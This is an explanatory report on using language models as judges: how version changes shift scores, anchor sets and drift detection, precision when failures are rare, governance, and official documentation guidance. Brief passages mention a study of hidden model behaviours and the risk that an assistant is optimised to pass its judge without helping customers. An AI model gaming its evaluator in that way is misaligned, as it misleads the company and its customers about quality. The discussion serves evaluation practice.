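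An endpoint may occasionally serve a different model from the one it is sold as. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a way to identify models from one-word answers to everyday questions. Of 96 endpoints, 92 matched the advertised model, but one sold as Llama 4 Maverick matched Gemma 4. The provider insisted that it was serving Llama but did not explain why its billed token counts matched Gemma's.

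Even a model that never changes will eventually become unavailable, and the date depends on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September.

### What a change of version does to the scores

MagicSchool, a US company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, uses language-model judges to check its products' output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vendor's upgrade to one judge cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day. The products had not become less accurate, but staff needed considerable time to establish that.

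That drop was too big to miss, but a smaller one could easily be mistaken for a real decline. A trend line that spans a change of judge connects scores measured on two different scales.

Sunkavalli measured five such changes on the Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000:

| Old judge → new judge | Change in average mark | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
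| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain. They had no consistent direction, since Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much more severe in the next. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its pupils' average fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human marks, even if their writing had not changed.

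Agreement with human marks clearly changed in four of the five cases, which refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes but agreement stays the same. A company that regularly checks agreement therefore has some chance of noticing a new judge, but an agreement figure doesn't show whether marks went up or down, or by how much. All five cases were changes between named versions, so the study shows how far versions can differ but doesn't measure how often providers change a model without notice.

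The study also has no English results for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, because the provider stopped serving it to accounts like Sunkavalli's between the Portuguese and English marking.

### Identity checks, monitors and corrections

The simplest of several remedies Sunkavalli tested was an identity check, in which every judge marked the same 12 essays at temperature zero at three points in the study. The check revealed that Sonnet 4 had been withdrawn, because all 12 requests to it failed, but any other request to the model would have failed too. The study doesn't show whether 12 essays are enough to detect a subtle change in a judge.

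More frequent checks can catch subtle changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) altered a self-hosted model while a separate program tested it every hour. The program detected every alteration at the next test except a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 tests. Where a service returns an identifying code, software can also compare it on every call, as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) did with its main judge.

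These checks can show that a model has changed, but not whether its grading has. To test the grading, Sunkavalli had the old and new versions mark the same essays and checked whether the average difference in their marks was zero. With 20 essays, this test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smaller, 19-point shift took about 100 essays. A company should therefore decide how large a shift would matter to it before choosing how many items to use.

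The last remedy was to correct the judges' marks using essays that people had also marked. Without correction, the marks had a root-mean-square error of 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average severity reduced this to 167 when severity was estimated from 10 essays, 162 with 30, and 160 with 100. A correction that could also stretch or compress the scale reduced it to 154.

More essays hardly helped because the remaining error came mostly from disagreements about particular essays, which an average can't remove. At the pass mark of 600, correction with 100 essays cut the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. But the corrected marks wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

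The same method worked well for averages. When Sunkavalli corrected Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately with 100 essays, the false 133-point fall shrank to almost nothing on average, though a single correction would typically be off by about 7 points. A school could use corrected marks to track a year group's average, but it should not use them to decide which pupils pass.

### Changing judges step by step

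The support company can prepare for a change of judge with a procedure like this:

1. Pin the version, and note when the host plans to retire it.
2. Keep an anchor set, a fixed set of replies with staff labels and the current judge's verdicts.
3. Have the new judge grade the anchor set before it grades anything else, and rerun the old judge if it is still available.
4. Estimate the shift and its uncertainty.
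5. Convert the new results to the old scale, or restart the series with the new judge.
6. Mark the change on the chart.

The 300 replies that staff labelled in March can serve as the first anchor set. The company should save each one with the policy text that applied at the time. If the return period later changes from 30 days to 45, a judge given the new policy would fail replies that were correct in March, and the company would mistake this for a change in the judge. The company should also save the old judge's verdicts, since a provider may withdraw the model before anybody can run it alongside its replacement.

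Suppose the provider retires the company's judge at the end of August. The old judge passed 180 of the 300 anchor replies (60%) and the new one passes 150 (50%). The new judge fails 40 replies that the old one passed, and passes 10 that the old one failed. The shift and its standard error are:

shift = (10 − 40) / 300 = −10 percentage points

standard error = √(10 + 40 − 30²/300) / 300 = 2.3 percentage points

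The 95% interval for the shift runs from about −14.5 to −5.5 points, so chance in the choice of replies can't explain it. The judge's ordinary inconsistency can't explain it either. In the provenance record, 6% of verdicts changed when the same judge regraded the same replies, a rate that would change about 18 of 300 verdicts. Here 50 changed, most of them in the same direction.

The old judge passed 66% of replies in August and the new judge passed 58% in September, so the chart shows an 8-point fall. If the company simply adds back the 10 points, September becomes 68%, which looks like a small improvement.

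Neither is right. To see why, we need the staff labels on the anchor set. The new judge passes 135 of the 150 good replies, exactly as many as the old one, but only 15 of the 150 bad ones instead of 45. It is a better judge, and its advantage appears only on bad replies. The shift therefore depends on how many bad replies there are:

| Truly good replies | Old judge passes | New judge passes | Shift |
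|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 26% | −16 points |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| 60% | 66% | 58% | −8 points |
| 80% | 78% | 74% | −4 points |

August's 66% and September's 58% both correspond to an assistant whose replies are good 60% of the time, so the assistant's quality has not changed. The 10-point shift was correct for the anchor set, where half of the replies are good, but not for September's replies, of which 60% are good. The conversion in the table, like the Rogan–Gladen correction, assumes that error rates have not changed, so a fresh sample of staff labels would be safer.

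If the company has kept its old replies, a simpler solution is to have the new judge grade them all again, which puts the whole chart on one scale. Six months of replies need only 6,000 calls, which would cost about $25 at the price Sunkavalli paid. Conversion is mainly useful when a company has had to delete old replies for privacy reasons or wants to compare new results with figures it has already published.

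A chart of scores over time should have a visible break where the judge changed and show both judges' results for at least one month. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses a single panel of judges for all the scores in each version of its public leaderboard. If a model is no longer available for regrading, its old score stays on the leaderboard with a label naming the panel that gave it.

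### When no conversion will work

A new judge's marks can differ from the old one's in ways that a simple conversion cannot correct. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open-weight models mark the same machine-learning research proposals. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the average mark fell by 0.11 standard deviations, but the new version marked weak proposals 0.80 lower than the old one did and strong proposals 0.43 higher. Adding 0.11 to every mark would have moved the strong proposals' marks further from the old ones. A conversion that also stretched the scale explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual marks changed.

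The update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 was worse, because the new version gave 93% of proposals the same mark while still writing different and specific comments about each one. Anyone who read a few of the comments would have thought the judge was working. The same version still separated good work from bad on code reviews, so a test on code reviews alone would not have revealed its failure on proposals.

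Zhang and Yang suggest a test of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use. It has three rules, in this order:

- If more than half of the marks are identical, or the judge barely separates sound items from flawed ones, don't use it.
- If the two versions order the items less consistently than either version does when it grades them twice, regrade the old items with the new judge or keep the old judge.
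- If the versions disagree about which side of the threshold an item falls on in more than 10% of cases, correct the new marks using the anchor set.

They formalised these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the numbers are provisional. The anchor set can also understate a change between versions. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, marks fell by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchor proposals but by 0.73 on a larger collection. The two versions put 12.5% of the anchors on different sides of the threshold, compared with 33% of the larger collection. Correction reduced the 33% to 19%. Many of the anchors were deliberately clean or flawed examples, which is a good reason for the support company to use a random sample of real replies.

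Replacing a judge with a newer version isn't always worthwhile. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model as judges and found no statistically significant gain in accuracy in any of the nine comparisons. If the old version is still available and works, keeping it is often the better choice.

### Telling a worse assistant from a changed judge

Between planned changes, the company needs to know whether a fall in the pass rate comes from the assistant or the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing anchor items into the judge's normal work. These items and their labels never change, so if the judge's scores on them change, the judge has changed. If only the scores on new items fall, the likely cause is the assistant or a harder set of questions.

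Frequent checks make false alarms likely. A company that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weekly results are independent. Li simulated the common practice of repeating such a test on the most recent scores whenever a new one arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new anchor score that the judge has moved from its starting point. An alarm goes off if the gambler's money reaches $20. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. If the judge has changed, the money tends to grow until it sets off the alarm. This method identified a change from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. When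 Li instead gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

If both alarms go off at about the same time, Li's rule is always to treat the judge as the cause, because the main scores can't be trusted once the judge has changed. A real decline in the assistant could therefore stay hidden until the company has dealt with the problem in the judge. A company that finds the betting method too complicated can use a stricter threshold instead, such as 0.1% for each weekly test, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year to about 5%.

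### When failures are rare

Many companies use judges to find rare but serious failures, such as a reply that reveals another customer's address. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 replies, and a judge catches every case but also flags 1% of harmless replies. Among 100,000 replies:

- 100 are real failures, and the judge flags all of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the judge flags 999 of them.

Only 100 of the 1,099 flags are right, or about 9%, even though the judge is right about 99% of all replies. For half of the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless replies. In general:

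precision = (failure rate × share of failures caught) / (share of all replies flagged)

Small changes in the judge also matter more when failures are rare. If an update to the judge raised the share of harmless replies it flags from 1% to 1.5%, the number of flags would rise by 45% even though the assistant had not changed.

A judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so running it several times and flagging only the replies that fail every run prevents fewer false positives than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, three runs would reduce a 1% false-positive rate to one in a million. Yang and colleagues found that a panel of five runs of one small model was right 48% of the time on a difficult benchmark, compared with 46% for a single run.

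### The MagicSchool judges

MagicSchool's judges flagged about 140,000 failures among 2.5 million evaluations over six months. The company had a second language model check the flags, and that model disagreed with 94% of them. The judges run after the event and don't block anything, so false flags mainly took up the time of the analysts who review them.

Rohlfs and colleagues changed 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a mathematical error. They chose a model for each judge separately and rewrote most of the rubrics so that a reply would fail only if the problem was clear or affected the whole reply. They also had most of the judges grade each reply up to five times, and sent a reply to the main queue only if it failed every run. In an early trial with three of the judges, going from one run to three cut flags by about 40%, far less than would have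 been possible if the runs' errors were independent. The team's records suggest that the new rubrics had a larger effect than the repeated runs.

They measured the results on 2,482 artificial test cases, designed to be difficult:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

To check that the new judges still detected real failures, the team also wrote 570 cases with severe and obvious failures. The new judges caught all of them, whereas one of the old judges had caught only 73% of its cases. The set also led the team to reject at least one candidate rubric, which had passed a reply that answered a student's academic question but ignored the student's statement that everything was falling apart.

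The fall in false flags is too large to be due to chance, but the other results are less certain. The team used the same 2,482 cases to choose the new judges and to report their performance, so new cases would probably give somewhat worse results. The team also checked many of the earlier flags by applying fixed rules, but read all 88 of the later ones.

The severe cases are a weak test of what the judges miss. The team dropped any case that people found borderline or where the language models it consulted disagreed with people, so the set contains only failures that are easy to recognise. Some judges were tested on as few as 12 cases, and a judge that catches all 12 could still miss about a quarter of such failures. On the main test set, nobody labelled the replies that the judges passed, so the number of moderate failures they miss is unknown.

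Precision in real use could also be much lower than 49%. The judges gave about 52,000 verdicts on the test cases, including 45 false flags and 43 correct flags. If real failures were ten times rarer in ordinary conversations and the false-flag rate stayed the same, only about 9% of flags would be correct. The company could check by having analysts record whether each flag from real use was correct and read a random sample of the replies that passed.

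### Who owns the judge?

Someone has to notice these problems and have the authority to act on them. At MagicSchool, a trust and safety data scientist who used to be a teacher led the development of the judges, and another data scientist and two senior engineers reviewed them. The team recorded which decision each judge was meant to support. They could reject a version with good numbers if its rubric no longer described the failure in a way they could defend.

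The support company could divide the work in a similar way:

| Decision | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| What counts as a helpful reply | The support managers |
| Daily running, the anchor set and the record of changes | A named owner outside the team that builds the assistant |
| Whether a new model, prompt, rubric or parser may go into use | A second person who did not propose the change |
| Whether to suspend the judge | The owner, without waiting for approval |
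| Whether to use it again, or for a new purpose | The same second person |

The judge's owner should be outside the assistant's team because that team benefits from a high pass rate. Suspending the judge should be easier than restarting it, since missing a month of results usually does less harm than reporting wrong ones. Each new use needs approval because a judge that suits one use can be dangerous in another. For example, Rohlfs and colleagues flag a reply only when every run fails it, and they warn that this rule would be wrong for a system that protects students in real time.

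Even small changes, such as a corrected parser, need approval and a record. The owner should save the judge's full text as well as its verdicts. In an experiment where judges debated each other, Yang and colleagues saved the verdicts but not the text, so they couldn't tell how many changes of verdict came from the debate and how many from parser failures.

The company should write down in advance when it will stop using the judge. Reasonable grounds include an unexplained shift on the anchor set, a judge version that nobody can confirm, and a Youden's J below the company's minimum on a fresh sample of staff labels. The judge also loses its approval if the company changes its definition of helpfulness, because the old labels no longer apply.

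If the owner discovers in September that the judge changed in June, the company should also add a note to every figure it published for the months in between, regrade the saved replies with a judge it has checked, and tell anyone who made a decision based on the old figures.

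## Who asks for this documentation, and do evaluators supply it?

Nobody has required the support company to keep any of these records. The official advice on language-model judges is voluntary. The European code for the most capable models has more force, but it would not normally cover a customer-support assistant.

### What official bodies ask for

In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released AI 800-2, a draft on how to run automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and took comments until 31 March. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, writing that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" and that it hoped to encourage their "voluntary adoption". The January draft was still the version other governments' institutes cited in July. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*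 (2026) opened comments on a separate draft about uplift, meaning how much a system improves people's performance at a task.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) outlines the advice in NIST's January draft, which is that evaluators should document their settings, share details and data, and qualify their claims. If an evaluation uses a judge, the settings would naturally include the judge's. Some of the wording is weak. Evaluators should "consider" reporting results for individual items, and NIST treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

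The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further on transcripts, and their reason applies to customer support. They had a language model read full transcripts of AI agents handling customer-service tasks and quote the evidence for every rule an agent broke. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which did not show up in the agents' accuracy scores. Because the model quoted its evidence, anyone with the transcripts can check its findings.

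In the US National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA)'s *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil-society groups asked for high-stakes systems to be monitored after release, including a written plan for replacing the judge model. NFHA had tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race, and found that its evaluation could break if the provider withdrew the judge model. By reading the raw data, its staff also found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

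The most detailed official advice on judges is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* document. The Network has ten members, including the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, and this was its first such document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It addresses third-party evaluators, who test AI systems that other organisations built. They should:

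- decide explicitly whether to automate the grading, since automation encourages people to measure whatever a machine can easily score
- validate the judge "against human judgements on a representative sample"
- use the same criteria, rubric and grader for every system they compare
- keep the judge's logs as well as the evaluated system's
- record the model version, provider, scoring settings and code commit (an identifier for the exact state of the evaluation software)
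- document each change to the prompts or rubric, with the reason for it and its effect on the results.

The Network puts some other methods from earlier sections in weaker terms. Evaluators "may also consider" using several judges or prediction-powered inference.

This advice covers much of a provenance record, but it has gaps. An evaluator could keep the judge's logs, as the Network advises, and still leave the judge's name out of its public report. The instruction to record "the model version" does not specify which model, so a hurried reader could apply it only to the evaluated system. The Network tells evaluators to check the judge for bias but does not mention the judge's relationship to the system it grades.

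### Which duties are binding?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a binding duty. As the Network summarises it, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects what the evaluator meant to test rather than a flaw in the method, and external validity means it also holds in real use. Nobody can reproduce a judge's scores without its version, prompt and settings, so these requirements should apply indirectly to judges.

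Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and following the code is one way to show that they comply. The support company built its assistant on somebody else's model, so this duty would normally fall on that model's developer.

Researchers have proposed their own rules for papers. The multilingual survey *Challenges and Recommendations* provides a checklist and recommends that any paper with a judge answer all the relevant questions on it. The first questions establish whether the judge graded a model's outputs or labelled other text, because a paper may do both. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) includes comparing the judge with people in a pilot among the steps for building a benchmark. Authors can ignore such proposals unless a journal or conference makes them a condition of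 publication.

| Guidance | Intended for | Force | What it means for a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 800-2 draft | Developers, deployers and outside evaluators | Voluntary | Document settings, share details and qualify claims |
| The Network's document | Outside evaluators | Voluntary | Compare it with people, keep its logs and record its settings |
| EU code, Appendix 3 | Developers of the most capable models | Optional to sign, but helps show compliance with a binding law | Its results must be valid and reproducible |
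| Researchers' checklists | Authors of papers | None, unless a journal or conference adopts them | Answer questions about its use and accuracy |

Buyers can make voluntary advice binding by putting it in a contract. NIST encouraged procurement specialists to comment on its draft. A retailer that wanted to license the support assistant could insist on seeing the judge's version, its prompt and the comparison with staff labels before accepting the 60% figure.

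A formal standard may follow. In July 2026 NIST released draft templates for public documentation of AI systems, as part of a project to speed up standard-setting, and took comments until 16 September. Templates like these could sensibly include a few questions about judges.

### How often do researchers check their judges?

The largest count of current practice covers research on text generation, such as summaries, translation and dialogue. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers at four conferences, then analysed the 3,334 on open-ended text generation. The share that used a language model as a judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period and is now less common than model judges.

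Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported comparing a judge with human evaluation. This appears to be a share of all the year's papers, including those that used no judge. If so, about 35% of the papers that used a judge also compared it with human evaluation (16 / 46).

This survey used language models to read the papers, so those models need the same scrutiny as any other judge. Yang and colleagues report that people who read 110 of the papers agreed with the models' combined answer about 95% of the time on whether a paper used a judge. On a separate sample of 90 papers, they agreed 89% of the time on whether the paper compared the judge with people. Errors of that size could move the 16% by several points, but could hardly turn it into a large majority.

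The survey looked for comparisons only in papers that used both a judge and human evaluation, so a paper that relied on an earlier study's validation would count as having none. This is reasonable because a judge's accuracy on one task is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. Yang and colleagues found that judges agreed with people about overall quality, but that agreement fell sharply on narrower criteria such as fluency. A paper that reports a judge's fluency scores therefore needs to compare them with human ones.

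*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies and found that 36 involved at least one human evaluator, with a median of three among those 36. Involving these experts did not necessarily validate the judge, because in some studies they created the reference answers against which the judge was compared.

Other checks were much rarer. In 36 of the 49 studies, the researchers did no bias testing. Two studies tested whether the judge favoured its own outputs, and none tested whether its scores stayed stable over time. That omission is worrying because 27 of the studies used only GPT models as judges, and a hosted model can change or disappear.

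Li and colleagues also warn that a judge and an assistant from the same family may have the same gaps in medical knowledge. If those gaps include a dangerous drug interaction, the judge will pass an answer that overlooks it. Comparing the judge's grades with doctors' grades could reveal the problem, but only if the sample includes such a case and the doctors recognise the error.

### The version is missing more often than the prompt

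A study of software-engineering papers gives a more detailed picture of what authors disclose. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) covers language models in general, whether or not they served as judges. These are the shares of papers that reported each item:

| Item | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 92% |
| Full text of the prompt | 70% |
| Any refinement of the prompt during the research | 47% |
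| Results from different versions of the prompt | 44% |
| Prompting as a possible threat to the findings | 23% |
| Exact version of the model | 16% |

The study counted a version as exact only if the authors gave something like a date or snapshot number, which is the right test for a hosted judge.

The ranking is surprising because the version is one of the easiest items to supply. Copying a date from a configuration file takes seconds, while a full prompt can fill a page of an appendix. Effort cannot explain why so few authors give the version. More likely, they think the model's name is enough, or nobody asks them for more. If so, a single question on a submission form could lead many more of them to report it.

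The lower rates for prompt changes are harder to interpret, because some authors may have kept their first prompt and had no changes to report. A form with the question "How many prompts did you try?" would distinguish them from authors who tried several and reported only the last.

### Five checks compared

Researchers who do check their judges can mean very different things by it. Four papers from 2026 and HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions, all use language models as graders:

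- *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models uphold the norms of honest research when users try to talk them out of it.
- *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) presents Brain Researcher, a system that analyses brain-imaging data.
- *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) measures how well models' reports about themselves reveal hidden behaviour.
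- *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) tests models on a problem from a competition in planning space missions.

The table compares how the researchers checked their judges. The HealthBench figures are those that Li and colleagues give in their review.

| Publication | What they checked | Who did the checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SciIntBench* | 997 responses, about 200 for each of five ways of wording the request | Three people, independently | Two judges agreed with the majority on 90.8% and 91.5% of the responses they graded |
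| *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* | 272 graded results, a random 20% | The researchers, by hand | 96% agreement |
| *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* | The final labels behind the headline figures | The first author, three volunteers and two language models | Agreement reported for each group and for all raters together |
| *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* | Whether marks repeat, and whether the judge has favourites | The same judge and other models | Measures of consistency between marks |
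| HealthBench | The judge's grading | Physicians | Agreement of 0.57 to 0.71, against 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians |

SciIntBench used two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Opus appears slightly better, with 91.5% agreement, but it returned a valid judgment for only 973 of the 997 responses. If we count the other 24 as wrong, its agreement falls to 89.3%, below GPT-5.5's 90.8%. Someone choosing between the two would need to decide whether to count an invalid judgment as a failure or ask the judge again. Readers can see this choice because the paper gives both totals, 973 and 997.

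The Brain Researcher team had the highest agreement, 96%, but a weaker procedure. They compared each result with the verdict the judge had already recorded, so they may sometimes have deferred to it. SciIntBench's annotators instead labelled every response independently, using the judges' rubric. Most of the verdicts behind the 96% also came from one benchmark, where people confirmed 234 of 245. They confirmed all 15 on another and all 12 on a third, but 12 items are too few to prove much.

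However, the Brain Researcher team released the full sheet of graded items and the seed used to draw the random sample. Anyone who suspects the checkers were too generous can review the same 272 results, which makes this release more useful than a higher agreement figure with no data.

In the study of self-reports, the researchers checked the final labels because their pipeline combined several decisions into each one. If a label depends on three independent decisions, each correct 95% of the time, all three will be correct only about 86% of the time (0.95³). Checking the decisions separately would therefore make the pipeline look more accurate than it is. The support company should also check the final labels if it ever replaces its single verdict with separate checks for policy, tone and next steps.

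The choice of raters in that study is less convincing. The first author knew what the paper was trying to show, and the two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could make the same mistakes as the judge. Reporting each group's agreement separately largely solves this, since a sceptical reader can look at the volunteers' results alone.

The space-mission paper used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge. It measured whether repeated marks agreed and had other models mark the answers with their authorship hidden. Both tests are useful, but neither compares the judge with an expert, so they would miss a mistake about orbital mechanics that all the models shared.

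HealthBench reports agreement as macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each type of verdict equal weight and reaches 1 when two graders always agree. The judge agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. That is probably the most one can ask of an agreement study, and the benchmark drew on 262 physicians, far more than most companies could recruit. But the agreement scores don't show whether the judge is too lenient on average.

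All five could truthfully answer "yes" to "Did you check the judge?", but a reader would learn almost nothing from that answer alone.

### Is the paperwork worth the cost?

Documentation takes time that a small evaluator could spend on testing. The Network recognises the problem but leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first.

Some fields take much longer to complete than others. Most of the support company's provenance record comes straight from its software, and writing it up might take an afternoon. The staff labels take the most time. If two people each spend three minutes on every reply, labelling 300 replies takes 30 hours of staff time.

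A short mandatory core would put most of the burden where it is cheapest. The company could have to publish:

1. the judge's exact version and the dates of use
2. the rubric and the prompt
3. the number of replies graded, passed and left unreadable
4. the judge's relationship to the assistant
5. the number of replies on which the judge and people agreed and disagreed, in each direction, or a statement that nobody has compared them.

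Everyone can supply the core if "nobody has compared them" is an acceptable answer. Writing it takes no extra work, and readers who see it will know to treat the 60% as one judge's opinion. It also gives companies a reason to do the comparison, because few will want to print that sentence under an advertisement.

Evaluators can document more when the stakes are higher. A judge that helps a company choose between two greetings does not need as much documentation as one that grades medical advice. Li and colleagues' MedJUDGE framework divides medical uses into three levels of risk, and NFHA and the other groups want stricter standards for areas such as housing, lending and healthcare.

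A core set of checks can also shrink as evidence accumulates. The "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" that Norman and colleagues recommend omits a routine test of whether judges favour long answers, because the effect was tiny for all the judges they studied. They tried only one rubric for comparing pairs, however, so an evaluator with a different rubric might still want the test.

### Can a good form hide a bad judge?

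A company could carefully complete every field in the documentation and still have a judge that passes replies with the wrong refund deadline. The documentation might even do harm if readers take a long record as a sign of quality. There is little evidence on whether it helps or harms, since even Chehbouni and colleagues published their cards without testing them.

The form should ask "How many of the replies that staff failed did the judge pass?" rather than "Have you validated the judge?", which invites a yes. An evaluator can't give the number, which is 45 of 150 in the support company's case, without comparing the judge's grades with the staff's. The form should also ask for the sample size, because Dev and colleagues note that agreement on a small set of examples gives limited assurance about how a judge will handle ordinary variations in wording and layout.

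Documentation can also be useful when it doesn't improve the original measurement. SciIntBench publishes enough detail for readers to recalculate the two judges' agreement and correct the impression its summary figures give about which judge is better.

This works only if someone reads the details. Buyers, regulators and rivals have a reason to read them, but ordinary customers don't.

### Private judges and published prompts

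Some companies can't disclose everything about their judge. If they rent a model, they can give the name and version they requested and write "unknown" for anything the provider doesn't disclose. A company that trained its own judge and regards the rubric as a trade secret is in a different position, because it knows the information it is withholding.

Such a company could give an outside auditor confidential access. The auditor would read the prompt, rerun the judge on a random sample of saved replies and compare the saved logs with the company's list of prompts it tried and dropped. The audit would need the logs that the Network tells evaluators to keep. The published report would name the auditor and state which materials the company had withheld from them.

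Readers would then have to trust the auditor, who may depend on the company for future work. A second judge with open weights offers a check that doesn't require this trust. Chehbouni and colleagues' LLJ Cards include a question on whether evaluators with a proprietary judge also offer an open-source alternative.

Suppose an open-weight judge passes 44% of the same 1,000 replies. This may still be consistent with the 60%, because correcting each judge's pass rate with the staff labels could bring both to about 50%.

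The two results support each other less than they seem to, because both corrections use the same 300 labels. If staff were too generous, both estimates would be too high. The second judge mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on a secret model. To repeat the test, outsiders would also need the replies, so the company would have to publish a sample with customers' personal details removed.

Publishing the prompt also carries a risk, because developers can then optimise a system to score well with the judge instead of to help its users. The risk is greatest for public benchmarks, where many outside developers compete for a high score. Organisers can publish the rubric but show the full prompt only to auditors until they replace it, and then make the old prompt public.

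Keeping the judge's prompt secret would do little to protect the support company, because its own engineers wrote the prompt and build the assistant. It would be better protected if staff labeled a fresh random sample of replies from time to time. If the judge's pass rate rises from 60% to 75% while staff still pass about half of the replies, the company may have made the assistant better at getting passes from the judge without making it more helpful to customers.
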